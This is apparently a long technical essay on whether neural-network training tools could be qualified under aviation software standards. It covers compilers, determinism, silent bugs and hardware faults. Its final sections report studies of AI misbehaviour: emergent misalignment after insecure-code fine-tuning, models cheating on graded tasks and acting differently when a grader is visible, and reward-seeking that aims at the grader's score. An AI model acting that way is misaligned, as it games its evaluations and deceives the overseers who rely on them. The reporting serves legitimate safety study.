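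The compiler works in 20 passes, with 11 intermediate languages between C and machine code. Kästner and colleagues describe how its developers defined each language mathematically, proved that each pass of the main translation preserves behaviour, and combined these results into one. The proof is 100,000 lines long and took six person-years.

C does not define what happens when the faulty airspeed routine reads past the end of its list, so the read falls under the exception for undefined behaviour and the theorem holds whatever the display then shows. A company must therefore show separately that the source code contains no such read. Kästner and colleagues point to sound static analysers, such as Astrée, for this purpose. Together, the analysis and the theorem show that the compiled code is also free of the error.

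Yang and colleagues spent about six processor-years testing CompCert with Csmith and found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code. One caused it to evaluate a comparison with −1 as false when it should have been true. All six were in a part of the compiler's front end that the proof did not cover, and the main developer later extended the proof to some of that code.

Two further bugs came from the mathematical description of the processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number in an instruction fit into 16 bits. CompCert therefore wrote instructions with numbers that were too large, and the assembler rejected them. The proof was valid but relied on this description.

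The researchers found no bugs in the proved middle part of CompCert, although they found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler in the study. By early 2011, the version of CompCert then in development was the only compiler they had tested for which Csmith could not find any wrong-code errors. This is strong evidence for the value of the proof, because the same method had quickly found errors in other compilers. The results also show that the remaining risk is in the unproved parts and in the definitions of the languages.

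MTU adopted CompCert for the controller of its nuclear emergency engines and gained credit for it under IEC 60880, a nuclear software standard. The controller's build process combines all three routes. A SCADE generator, which MTU treats as validated, generates C code for the control algorithms. CompCert compiles this code together with handwritten C code. An ordinary assembler and linker then produce the executable, and Valex checks their output.

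Aviation took longer. CompCert was first released publicly in 2008. In March 2026, the CompCert project reported on its news page that the compiler had been qualified for a new multi-function computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprops. According to the project, this was the first time a company could claim credit under DO-178C for using a compiler on critical avionics software. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, did the work with guidance from Airbus, and the project calls it a huge effort.

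The compiler's credit comes from showing that properties of the source code still hold in the object code, even with optimisation. *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, AbsInt's announcement in Aerospace Innovations, explains that formal verification of the source can then replace some tests of the executable against the low-level requirements. Other tests are still needed because the theorem does not cover running time, for example, or errors in the requirements.

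The 18-year gap suggests that a proof alone does not satisfy a certification standard. In 2017, Colaço and colleagues already called the fit between formal methods and these standards a challenge that was not purely scientific. They hoped to get a machine-checked proof of KCG as well and connect it with CompCert, which would give a proven path from diagram to assembly code. At the time, a research prototype provided such a path for part of SCADE's core language.

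### From a trained network to source code

Each of these routes needs an exact relation between a tool's input and its correct output. The requirements for KCG define that relation as translation rules, Valex tests it for each file, and CompCert's theorem states it for all programs. Once training has ended, a neural network also has such a relation to the code that implements it, because its weights are fixed numbers in fixed formulas.

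Take a single unit of a network that has two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and an added constant of 0.5, and that replaces any negative result with zero. A code generator could write it in two lines of C:

y = 2.0*x1 - 1.0*x2 + 0.5;
if (y < 0.0) y = 0.0;

Inputs of 3 and 1 must give 5.5, and inputs of 1 and 4 must give 0. If the generator swapped the two weights, the first pair would give 0, and a tester would see the error without knowing what the network is for. The same rule covers every unit of this type, however many the network has. A developer can therefore write it into the tool requirements, and a set of sample layers can represent the rest, as sample models do for KCG.

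AIDGE is a French open-source platform intended for this step. It imports a trained network, or trains one itself, and generates source code for a chosen processor. In *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues argue that the usual platforms, TensorFlow and PyTorch, fall short of basic certification requirements. Their most serious objection is that the additional modules that put the network onto the target hardware are proprietary or hard to inspect.

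In 2024, when the AIDGE project was in its early stages, it aimed to make the tool deterministic and reproducible, and to label each layer identically in the network and in the source code so that an engineer could trace one to the other. It also aimed to give every model and operation an unambiguous formal description. Another French tool, ACETONE, also writes C code from trained networks. A working group on ONNX, a common file format for networks, is also addressing the need for exact descriptions and is preparing a profile for safety-related uses.

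Exact descriptions matter because computer arithmetic rounds. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in that order gives 1. Adding the last two first gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Two generators that add the same layer's terms in different orders can therefore produce different outputs, and a tester cannot call either one wrong unless the description fixes the order or states a tolerance. Ansys uses a tolerance to compare such results in its compiler kit.

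Shrinking a network to fit a small computer is harder to cover by rules. Engineers often store the weights with fewer digits, and a tool can do this by an exact rule, such as rounding 0.137 to 0.14. However, following the rule does not guarantee that a runway detector will still find the runway. Perotto and colleagues therefore ask developers to demonstrate that such changes keep the required quality, which means testing the network itself.

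A qualified generator for networks could earn credit much like KCG's, but it would leave open whether training had produced suitable weights.

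## Applying the rules to gradient training

A code generator for networks has exact rules to follow because the weights already exist when it runs. Training produces those weights. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report from a joint EASA and Daedalean project on a network that spots other aircraft in camera images, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) consider placing training under criterion 1. They warn that it might be impossible to meet the requirements for a criterion 1 tool with the hardware and software that developers use for training.

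How much this matters depends on what a company claims for the tool. Pothon sums up the purpose of qualifying a code generator as "What is in the model is in the code". The matching claim for training is that what is in the training recipe is in the weights, meaning that the tool calculated the weights correctly. A company that wants to stop testing its networks must make the stronger claim that the weights make the network perform its intended function. A company would have to answer DO-330's demands very differently for these two claims.

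### The recipe as an input file

A code generator takes a model file and some options as input, while a training program takes the whole training recipe. Cima and colleagues see this as the difference between training and compilation, because everything in the training process, from the data to the specialised hardware, influences the result.

A compiler's version and options also change the executable, but two correct compilers produce executables that behave alike wherever the C standard defines the program's behaviour. No comparable document specifies the output a network must produce for each input. If changing the random seed produces different weights, the two networks may behave differently without either being a mistranslation.

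DO-330 also distinguishes a tool's input from the environment in which it runs, but training makes the two hard to separate. Developers train most networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which add many numbers in parallel. The order of addition affects rounding, as the earlier sum with 100,000,000 showed, so the processor is part of the input as well as the environment. A company would have to fix the processor, driver and library versions as exactly as the data files.

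### Requirements for correct calculation

With the recipe fixed, a company could write operational requirements much like those for a code generator. For example, the training program might have to:

- read every example in the listed data files and stop if a file is damaged
- form batches in the order that the random seed determines
- compute the loss by a stated formula, and its gradient by a stated rule for each type of layer
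- move each weight by the step size times the gradient
- stop after a stated number of steps and write the weights in a stated format.

The rules for the gradient and the update take the place of translation rules. A tester can check them without knowing what the network is for. The earlier one-weight network had a loss of (w × 2 − 6)², which is 16 at w = 1. If the tester raises w by 0.001, the loss falls by 0.016 to 15.984, so the gradient must be close to −16. The faulty program that omitted a factor of 2 would return −8 and fail the check.

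A requirement for the final weights is harder to write. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² is zero at both w = 1 and w = −1. With a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at 0.00000001 reaches 1 in about 60 steps, while a run that starts at −0.00000001 reaches −1, so a difference the size of a rounding error grows to 2. Every step in both runs is correct, but no useful tolerance on the final weight would accept both. Experiments have shown that training runs of large networks also diverge from one another.

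The company can therefore either require identical weights down to the last digit, which means fixing the order of every addition, or set a tolerance for a single step and accept any run whose steps all meet it. Both requirements can be verified, so qualification for correct calculation is possible in principle.

Tests on representative inputs can also support this claim, with equivalence classes like those for a code generator. A training program treats all layers of one type alike, so a correct gradient for a small convolution layer (a layer that applies the same few weights across an image) is evidence that the gradients for larger ones are correct too.

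Nobody knows how to draw the classes for intended function. If a program has trained a good runway detector, that is weak evidence that it will train a good detector of taxiway signs, or even a good runway detector from another set of images. The result depends on what the images contain, which can differ between two data sets with the same format, size and layer types.

### Bad data

DO-330's robustness tests require a tool to respond safely to abnormal input. A training program can do this clearly for some failures, such as by stopping if an image has no label. Training can also diverge if the step size is too large. With a step size of 0.3 instead of 0.05, the weight in the one-weight network goes from 1 to 5.8 and then to −0.92, moving further from the right value of 3 each time. A requirement could be that the program stops and writes no weights when the loss keeps rising.

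A plausible but wrong label, by contrast, creates no abnormal condition for the program to detect. If someone records the target as 7 instead of 6, training drives w to 3.5, and the loss falls to zero just as it would with the right label.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel trained a network to find runway signs in images from a flight simulator. They reviewed the cases in which the trained network failed its tests and found two common causes. Some of the boxes marking the signs' positions were imprecise because of errors in how the simulated data had been set up, and some conditions had too few training images. Neither fault was in the training program, so qualifying it would not have helped.

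### Libraries, drivers and updates

The rules on external components are the biggest practical obstacle, even to showing that a tool calculates correctly. Cima and colleagues describe a typical training system as a stack of four layers. The top layer is a framework such as TensorFlow, which in April 2021 had more than 9,500 source files in C++ and 3,000 in Python. The layers below it are a library of fast routines for common operations, the software that runs jobs on the GPU, and the driver. These three layers are proprietary on the widely used Nvidia chips. The library may contain several implementations of one operation and select among them according to the data and the hardware. If the company rents cloud computers, it also has to ensure that they execute the expected instructions.

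A company could avoid most of the TQL-1 tests of external functions by writing a small training program in plain code for an ordinary processor. That may be practical for a network with a few thousand weights, but it would be extremely slow for the kind of object detector that Cima and colleagues discuss, which can have about 100 million.

The company could also train on GPUs and check the results with a second tool. A slow, trusted program could load the weights saved before a training step, repeat the step and compare the results. This would fit Cima and colleagues' observation that a training system does not need very high reliability as long as someone detects its errors. But if the second program repeats only a sample of steps, it can miss faults in the others, and if it repeats them all, the company has in effect trained the network with the slow program.

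Updates are also harder to check for a training program than for a code generator. After a driver update, the user of a code generator can regenerate an old project's code and compare the files. Identical files are strong evidence that nothing has gone wrong. A user who repeats an old training run may find that every weight has changed slightly because the new driver adds numbers in a different order. Comparing the weights cannot distinguish this from an error, but the single-step tests still can.

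When developers add a thousand images to the training data and retrain the network, the training tool has not changed and needs no requalification, but every weight in the network may be different. An engineer who changes one block of a SCADE diagram can compare the old and new code and look for effects outside that block. Retraining does not confine its changes to one part of the network, so the developers have to test the whole network again.

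### How much credit correct calculation would earn

A company that overcame all this and qualified its training program at TQL-1 for correct calculation would gain little. DO-178C has no objective that a network's weights match its training recipe. Its objectives concern whether the software complies with requirements, and a correctly calculated network may not comply. The company would still have to run every test of the network that it would have run without qualification.

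Qualifying the training tool would still have some benefits. If the network fails a test, engineers can rule out faulty arithmetic and look at the data. The company can also show that the network on the aircraft came from the data its reviewers approved. But these benefits would hardly justify the cost of TQL-1.

Cima and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the credit is small. Statistical guarantees about a network's error on new inputs typically depend on the kind and size of network, the number of examples and the error measured on them. They usually do not depend on how training found the weights, so in theory the training process is irrelevant. A developer can measure the error on the inference model, running on the aircraft's own type of computer, so that the result includes any accuracy lost in converting the network. Cima and colleagues would still keep the training record as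 a sanity check, which does not require a qualified tool, because a smoothly falling loss can support a safety argument.

### Two weights and one example

The claim of intended function would earn much more credit, because it could replace tests of the network. The problem with this claim can be shown with a very small network that combines the readings x1 and x2 of two airspeed sensors into the output w1x1 + w2x2, on a scale where 1 stands for 250 knots. In its only training example, both sensors read 1 and the true speed is 1. The loss is (w1 + w2 − 1)².

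The gradient is 2(w1 + w2 − 1) for each of the two weights, so every step moves both by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. At (0, 0), the error is −1 and both gradients are −2. With a step size of 0.25, one step takes the weights to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is zero. At (0.8, −0.2), the error is −0.4 and both gradients are −0.8, so one step of the same size takes the weights to (1, 0), where the loss is also zero. Smaller steps lead to the same two points more slowly.

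| Starting weights | Final weights | Loss | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, −0.2) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−3, 3) | (−2.5, 3.5) | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Suppose ice blocks the second sensor in flight, so that it reads zero while the aircraft flies at 250 knots. The input is then (1, 0). The network with weights (0.5, 0.5) shows 125 knots, and the one with weights (1, 0) shows 250. If ice blocks the first sensor instead, the network with weights (1, 0) shows zero. The third network shows −625 knots in one case and 875 in the other.

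Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the example perfectly, and the starting weights alone determine which pair training reaches. Developers commonly choose these at random, so the display after a sensor failure would depend on the random seed. Qualifying the training program would give no reason to prefer one result over another. Ten thousand more examples would not help either if the two sensors agreed in all of them.

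### The data set as the specification

A defender of qualification could reply that the engineers in this example left out the cases they cared about. If they had included sensor failures, the data would have defined the correct response. On this view, the data set is the specification, and training translates it into a program much as a generator translates a diagram.

The best argument for qualifying training is that the data serve as requirements, because for many tasks nobody can write the specification in any other way. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* gives the example of a runway. Neither text nor a model can define every way it could look in all weather and light, so developers use millions of images, "betting" that these will complete the requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, argues that data sets "directly define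 the system behavior" and so serve as high-level requirements.

They also treated the data as requirements in practice. They listed the conditions the images had to include: three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for the distance to the sign, the camera's height and its sideways offset. They tagged the images with these conditions, checked how well the images covered each one, and reviewed a sample. These steps are sensible and can reveal gaps in a data set, such as a lack of images with fog.

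But the listed conditions can combine in 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 ways. One of the project's two data sets had about 500 images, so most combinations had no image in that set. The list did not require every combination, and even a set that covered them all could have used countless different images for each combination.

Written requirements are finite, as training data is, but a written requirement can use general terms. "Show the average of the last eight readings" fixes the answer for any eight readings, including ones that no aircraft has ever recorded. A thousand worked averages fix only a thousand answers. In training, the architecture, the starting weights and the update rule extend those answers to other inputs.

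Perhaps the specification is the whole recipe, not just the data. This argument is harder to answer. Once the starting weights and step size are fixed, the two-sensor recipe determines one output for every possible input, so in a strict logical sense it is a complete specification.

Reviewers cannot check the training recipe as a specification when the network is large. DO-178C has them compare each requirement with the need above it. If the network had only two weights, they could work out that starting at (0, 0) means averaging the sensors, and object that this is unsafe when one fails. But no known method can predict from the recipe what a network with millions of weights will output for a new image. Reviewers would have to run the training and then test the network it produced, and such testing is the work that qualification was supposed to save.

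Projects do not treat their examples as binding requirements. The runway sign network had to detect signs with an average precision above 95%, so it could get nearly one labelled sign in twenty wrong and still pass, whereas a code generator that mistranslated one line in twenty would be useless. The images illustrate the task and help to measure performance, but the network passes or fails according to a requirement written in English.

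The data can still support a weaker, statistical claim. If the examples are a fair sample of what the network will meet in operation, its error on them is evidence of its average error on new inputs. Cima and colleagues have this kind of guarantee in mind, and they stress that the new inputs must follow the same distribution as the data. In the two-sensor example, if the sensors always agree in that distribution, all three networks have an average error of zero. The guarantee is then true for each network, but it does not cover a blocked sensor. It also applies only to a particular network and its measured error, so it provides no credit for the training program.

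### Problems with one checkable answer

For some problems, the data do determine the weights. Suppose the two-sensor network has a second training example, with inputs (1, 0) and target 1. The first weight must be 1 to fit the new example, so the second must be 0 to fit both. Gradient descent reaches these weights from every starting point if the step size is small enough.

The same holds for any model of this linear form with a squared loss, even if no weights fit all the examples exactly, as long as the examples vary enough to separate the effects of the weights. The loss is then bowl-shaped, and its gradient is zero only at the single lowest point.

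If training stops slightly early, a tester can use the length of the remaining gradient to limit how far the weights can be from the right ones. For the two examples above, with a loss that adds up their squared errors, the distance is at most 1.31 times the length of the gradient. If the gradient has length 0.001, the weights are within about 0.0013 of (1, 0).

This is the exact relation between input and output that training otherwise lacks. The operational requirements could specify that the tool returns the weights with the smallest squared loss, to within a stated distance. For some tasks, this might even be the intended function. If a system requirement defines a sensor's correction as the best straight-line fit to a set of wind-tunnel measurements, then the data and the fitting rule are the specification.

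In the cases where the argument for qualifying the training program succeeds, however, the company hardly needs to qualify it. The company could instead qualify a second program that checks the result by calculating the gradient once, at the final weights. This program would be much simpler than one that trains, and as a checking tool it would need a less demanding qualification level.

Something similar happens when the data set contains every possible input. A network that reads a single 8-bit number has only 256 possible inputs. A list of the right answers to all of them is a complete specification, and testing all 256 shows whether the network meets it, whatever program produced the weights.

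A deep network's loss usually has many low points, and the network's possible inputs are too numerous to list. A zero gradient doesn't guarantee that the loss is at its minimum. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has a zero gradient at w = 0, where its value is 1, but its minimum is 0. Cima and colleagues note that for bowl-shaped problems, one might bound the error using facts about the training run, such as the number of steps, but such guarantees are significantly harder to obtain for neural networks.

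### Where the proposals put the training step

The published proposals differ in how much they would rely on the training program, and Dmitriev and colleagues would rely on it most in their 2023 paper on tool qualification. They compare machine-learning workflows with the way tools are classified in DO-330 and in DO-200B, a standard for processing aeronautical data, and propose extended criteria to mitigate some of the known gaps in verifying networks. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, describe the paper as recommending adjustments to the tool standards.

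The proposal looks more promising for data management than for training. A program that splits images into training and test sets can have an exact requirement, for example that no image appears in both. A program that links images to the listed conditions can have one too, and the team behind the runway sign network plans to qualify its tool for this to reduce manual checking. Such tools would not have caught a plausible wrong label or a condition that nobody thought to list, but a tester can state what their correct output should be.

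In their earlier paper on Level D, Dmitriev and colleagues avoid the question by moving training out of the software process. System engineers train the network and hand it as a finished design to the software team, which treats it as low-level requirements and writes source code from it. The software team may also need some written requirements for details such as matrix arithmetic. The idea comes from an example in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, where system engineers supply a design model in the same way.

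The written requirements from which the engineers developed the network then serve as both system requirements and high-level software requirements. Testers must still show that the executable meets them, but the low-level objectives do not apply at Level D. The paper examines each objective and concludes that a project can meet all those that apply at Level D with standard methods.

This arrangement does not need a qualified training program. DO-178C's rule on tools applies to the processes that DO-178C requires, and training happens before they begin. The project also tests the resulting software against its high-level requirements, so no one relies on unchecked weights.

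Dmitriev and colleagues reject the option of loading the weights as a parameter data item file, which is DO-178C's term for a file, such as a configuration table, that changes what the software does without changing its executable code. This option might seem simpler because tools that write such files fall under criterion 1, so the training program would fit the standard's categories. However, DO-178C would then require the project to verify all the behaviour of the executable that results from the file's contents. A tester can do this for a table of eight speed limits by checking each entry and seeing its effect. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network, because each output depends on very many weights at once.

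The objective that a parameter file be correct and complete applies even at Level D, whereas the objectives for low-level requirements do not. A company that calls its weights a parameter file must therefore perform an impossible check, but it can avoid any check by calling the same weights low-level requirements. The reasoning follows the standard, but the solution relies on how little Level D requires, not on better knowledge of the weights.

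At Level C, the low-level objectives apply again. The runway sign team analysed 23 further objectives for a Level C version of its system. It met 14 directly. For another four, which concern testing the executable, it tested the network model instead. The remaining five include tracing the low-level requirements to the high-level ones and showing that tests cover them. The team could justify these five only through the design of the system, so it trained a second network with a different architecture on different data and added a monitor that blocks the output when the two networks disagree too much. With this design, each network needs to meet only Level D.

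## Experiments on training runs

A training run can fail to follow its training recipe because of a software bug or a faulty chip. It can also follow the recipe correctly and still produce a network that behaves in ways nobody intended. Researchers have found many examples of both problems, but a qualified training program would help with only the first.

### Why repeated runs differ

Before engineers look for errors in a run, they need to know how much two correct runs may differ. The differences come from rounding, which also made the earlier sum with 100,000,000 depend on the order of addition. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000, these numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. An ordinary processor usually adds a long list from one end to the other and rounds the same way every time. A GPU splits the list among thousands of parallel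 threads and combines their subtotals in a pattern that depends on the chip. Some GPU routines add each subtotal as soon as it is ready, so even the same chip may add them in a different order in the next run.

Each difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the result of the one before. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews studies of image classifiers and small or fine-tuned language models in which training runs diverged even though the researchers had fixed every random seed. A single tiny change early in a run could be enough to cause this.

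*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on the same machine, and most training frameworks have a mode for this. A reproducible program, as the paper uses the term, also gives the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. An aircraft maker might well need reproducibility, since aircraft stay in service for decades and the GPUs that trained their networks will become hard to find during that time.

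Fixing the order of addition solves only part of the problem. Some hardware calculates a × b + c in one operation and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. Two chips given the same random seed may produce different random numbers because each has its own generator. The order of the training data can also change with the number of GPUs that share the work. Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library that sets a fixed rule for each of these, often by matching the behavior of the least capable machine.

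### The price of identical weights

With this library, they trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The run took about 28 days on 48 GPUs. They published the data, the code, the weights at every hundredth step, and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) for every step. Anyone can replay a step on one ordinary computer and check that its hash matches the published one. No single machine could replay the whole run, so they propose that many auditors each check a few steps.

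This provides much of the check on correct calculation described in the last section, in which a slow second program repeats a training step. The replay needs no tolerance because the two results must be identical. A replay on another machine can reveal a hardware fault or training data that the developer did not disclose. However, it uses the same library as the original run. If the library's formula for a gradient lacked a factor of 2, every replay would give the same wrong result. DO-330's advice on using one tool to check another requires that no single error affect both, so a company would also need evidence that the library is correct, which is harder to obtain because the library is proprietary.

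The run cost about five times as much as it would have in an optimised version of PyTorch, a standard framework. Other work addresses parts of the problem at lower cost. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of one widely used routine can cut training throughput by up to 37.9%. It reschedules the routine's work, making the slow part up to 1.28 times as fast.

Running a finished model raises a similar problem, because the order of addition can depend on how many other requests the computer is handling at once. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab removed this dependence in 2025 and obtained identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Another team soon cut the loss to about 34%.

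Rounding can also change what a recipe does in practice. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a grader (usually a program) scores them, and the training program makes the highly scored answers more likely. Often one program generates the answers and another updates the weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports a large gap between the probabilities the two programs calculate for the same answer. The recipe calls for a model to learn from its own answers, but in effect the model learns from those of a slightly different one. The researchers traced part of the gap to how the software divides a model among GPUs, and made the two calculations agree exactly.

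*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes that exactly repeating a training run is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit, and the OPEN-1B run supports this. The result removes an obstacle to qualifying a training program, because a company must address determinism even for a tool at TQL-5, and EASA's guidance calls for repeatable learning. A fivefold cost would be prohibitive for the largest language models but might be acceptable for an aircraft's object detector, which is much smaller.

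A training recipe can be exactly repeatable and still be flawed, as Donaghy and colleagues found. To save time, they stored weights as 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 evenly spaced values. The training program correctly followed their original recipe, which had it adjust the spacing between these values as well as the weights. The spacing grew until it was larger than the weights, leaving mostly rounding error. After about 2,000 steps, the gradient in the first part of the network had grown past 1,000. They replaced suspected components one by one until they found the cause, then changed the recipe to recalculate the spacing from the current weights at each step.

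### Silent errors in training software

Software bugs, unlike rounding, make the program depart from its recipe. The most troublesome are silent, meaning the run finishes normally and the loss falls much as expected. *TTrace* (2025) reports silent bugs in software that spreads training over many GPUs. Engineers commonly watch the curves of loss and gradient size for signs of trouble, but a program with a wrong calculation, or a mistake in how GPUs exchange results, can produce curves very similar to those of a correct program.

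*TTrace* compares values inside the network with those from a reference program. To separate bugs from rounding, it derives a mathematical limit on how much two correct results could differ through rounding alone. A tester needs such a limit to state a tolerance for a single training step, so the work is directly relevant to how a company could write requirements for a training tool.

A reference program is not always available, and TrainCheck, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, learns rules from runs that engineers believe to be sound. It records the calls and values in those runs and looks for conditions that always hold. A rule might be that copies of the same weight on two GPUs are still identical after every update. TrainCheck then checks new runs for violations. According to the summary in *torchtest2* (2026), TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training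 iteration of when they occurred. Most of the 20 came from distributed training, compilers and frameworks.

This is an impressive result for an automatic method, though people had already found the 20 errors by other means. A bug present in all the reference runs could also become part of the rules.

Some checks need no training run. *torchtest2* is a tool for testing a model before training, and its paper also describes an older tool, DeepChecker, that begins with similar tests. One test checks the initial loss. If an untrained network gives each of ten classes the same probability, the usual loss for classification should be the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30, so a first loss of 9 suggests a mistake. Another test checks whether the program can fit a single batch of examples. The paper evaluated such tools by putting bugs into healthy models and measuring which tools detected them.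 A team qualifying a training program could use the same method to judge its own tests.

Frameworks and compilers turn the training program into instructions for a GPU. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) examines silent errors in the PyTorch compiler and calls compilers of this type critical but understudied. The paper cites earlier studies of silent bugs in the TensorFlow and Keras frameworks, and in programs that users wrote with PyTorch. Even a fully qualified framework from a vendor would not remove the bugs in users' programs, because each project writes its own training code.

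These studies collect bugs, so a company cannot use them to estimate the share of finished runs that contain one. The same is true of the Csmith study of ordinary compilers. The studies do show that silent errors occur in practice at every layer from the user's program down to the compiler.

### Faulty chips

A chip can also return a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists manufacturing defects, ageing components and radiation among the causes, and notes that this corruption gets past computers' error-correcting codes. The researchers tested, among other things, how the damage depends on which bit is wrong. Flipping the lowest bit of the 32-bit number 0.5 changes its value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about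 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Such faults have many opportunities to occur in large runs. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), leading training runs use tens of thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and evidence from production runs indicates that permanent or marginal defects silently alter gradients and weights. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examines the effect on parts of a calculation, one training step and a longer period of training. Wrong values were rare on average, but some differed from the correct ones by large factors.

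*TrainSDC* (2026) compared faults in different parts of a language model, measuring both the largest change in the loss after a fault and the change that remained at the end of training. Faults in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model draws on did more lasting damage. Faults elsewhere often caused larger jumps in the loss, but training then corrected them. When faults were frequent, unprotected training diverged, and the paper's protection method prevented this.

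Qualification would do little about a chip that fails in the third week of a training run. Under DO-330, the user verifies the tool in the environment where it is installed, but a chip that fails later affects only the runs that use it. With a compiler, an engineer can guard against such a fault by compiling again on another machine and comparing the files, which takes minutes. The equivalent for training is a replay like OPEN-1B's, which works only if someone replays the affected steps.

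For each of these software and hardware faults, engineers can state what the correct result of a training step would have been, so tool qualification and hardware checks could together, in principle, remove the faults. The following experiments concern runs in which nobody found a calculation error.

### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks repeatedly in the same way, changing only the random seed. The networks scored almost equally on the usual test set, which comes from the same source as the training data. Their scores differed much more on stress tests, which used inputs altered in ways that a network might meet in use, such as blurred photographs. The researchers found the same pattern in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing.

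They call the cause underspecification. A recipe can yield many networks that do equally well on the test set, without favouring those that also do well elsewhere. The network with two airspeed sensors was a small example, since every pair of weights that added up to 1 fitted its training example perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues showed that underspecification also affects networks of realistic size, trained on plenty of data.

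Later work on language models found variation even without stress tests. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training recipes by their scores, on the unstated assumption that repeating a recipe would repeat its score. It tested this assumption by changing only the seed. The variance between runs was about twice as large as that behind the usual error bar, so some of the differences it had reported were too small to mean anything.

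Models trained from different random seeds seem to agree more when they are larger. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how far apart such models' next-token predictions were during training. The predictions first became more alike, then moved sharply apart, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. Models also agreed more reliably on common words than on rare ones. If something similar holds for images, separately trained runway detectors would agree on ordinary approaches and differ on unusual ones, which matter more for safety.

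There is also evidence of stability. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs of language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Performance and internal development were generally very consistent across seeds. The researchers identified a few outlier runs and described what set them apart. This is encouraging for a company that can train its network ten times, but a company with only one network has nothing to compare it with. Runs with similar average performance can also differ in ways that no one measured, as in the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues.

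*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* also cites a case involving two versions of a model that differed only in the final part of their early training data. They refused requests alike after a first round of fine-tuning but differently after further, identical training, so testing them after the first round would not have revealed that they would diverge.

### Narrow training, broad effects

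Developers of large language models first train a network to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to shape its behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a previously well-behaved model to write insecure computer code. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. It advised a bored user to try expired medicines, and its suggestions for making money involved theft and violence.

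In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues changed the requests in the training examples to explain that the insecure code was for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. A small change in the wording of the examples, which no test of the training program would have detected, determined how the model behaved on unrelated topics.

If Betley and colleagues had trained their model with OPEN-1B's library and auditors had replayed every step, every fingerprint would have matched. The weights were presumably the right ones for a training recipe that included insecure code, so a perfect training tool would have produced the same model, with the same advice about medicines. Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit does not remove biases from a model, although it gives an auditor certainty about the data and steps from which any biases came.

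Other training has had narrower effects. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which invited cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model cheated readily on graded tasks, but in other situations it behaved no worse than the normal version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for instance. But when the researchers told the model that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

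Good behaviour can also spread beyond the tasks used to train it. OpenAI researchers added a small share of realistic conversations, designed to train traits such as truthfulness and fairness, to a model's reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests, some in fields that the conversations did not cover. Training on health data alone also reduced cheating on other tasks.

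A developer would like to know in advance which of these outcomes a recipe will produce. Betley and colleagues did not expect their result, and in each case researchers learned how far the effect had spread by testing the finished model. A runway detector outputs only positions in an image, so it cannot recommend expired medicines, but the experiments are relevant to aviation as evidence that training examples can change a network's behaviour on inputs very different from those examples.

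### Reward-seeking during a single run

A network that performs well throughout training may do so for a reason that fails later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates language models that pursue whatever the grader scores highly instead of what the developers want. Whenever the grader scores correctly during training, both aims lead to the same answers, so developers cannot tell from the scores which aim a model has learned.

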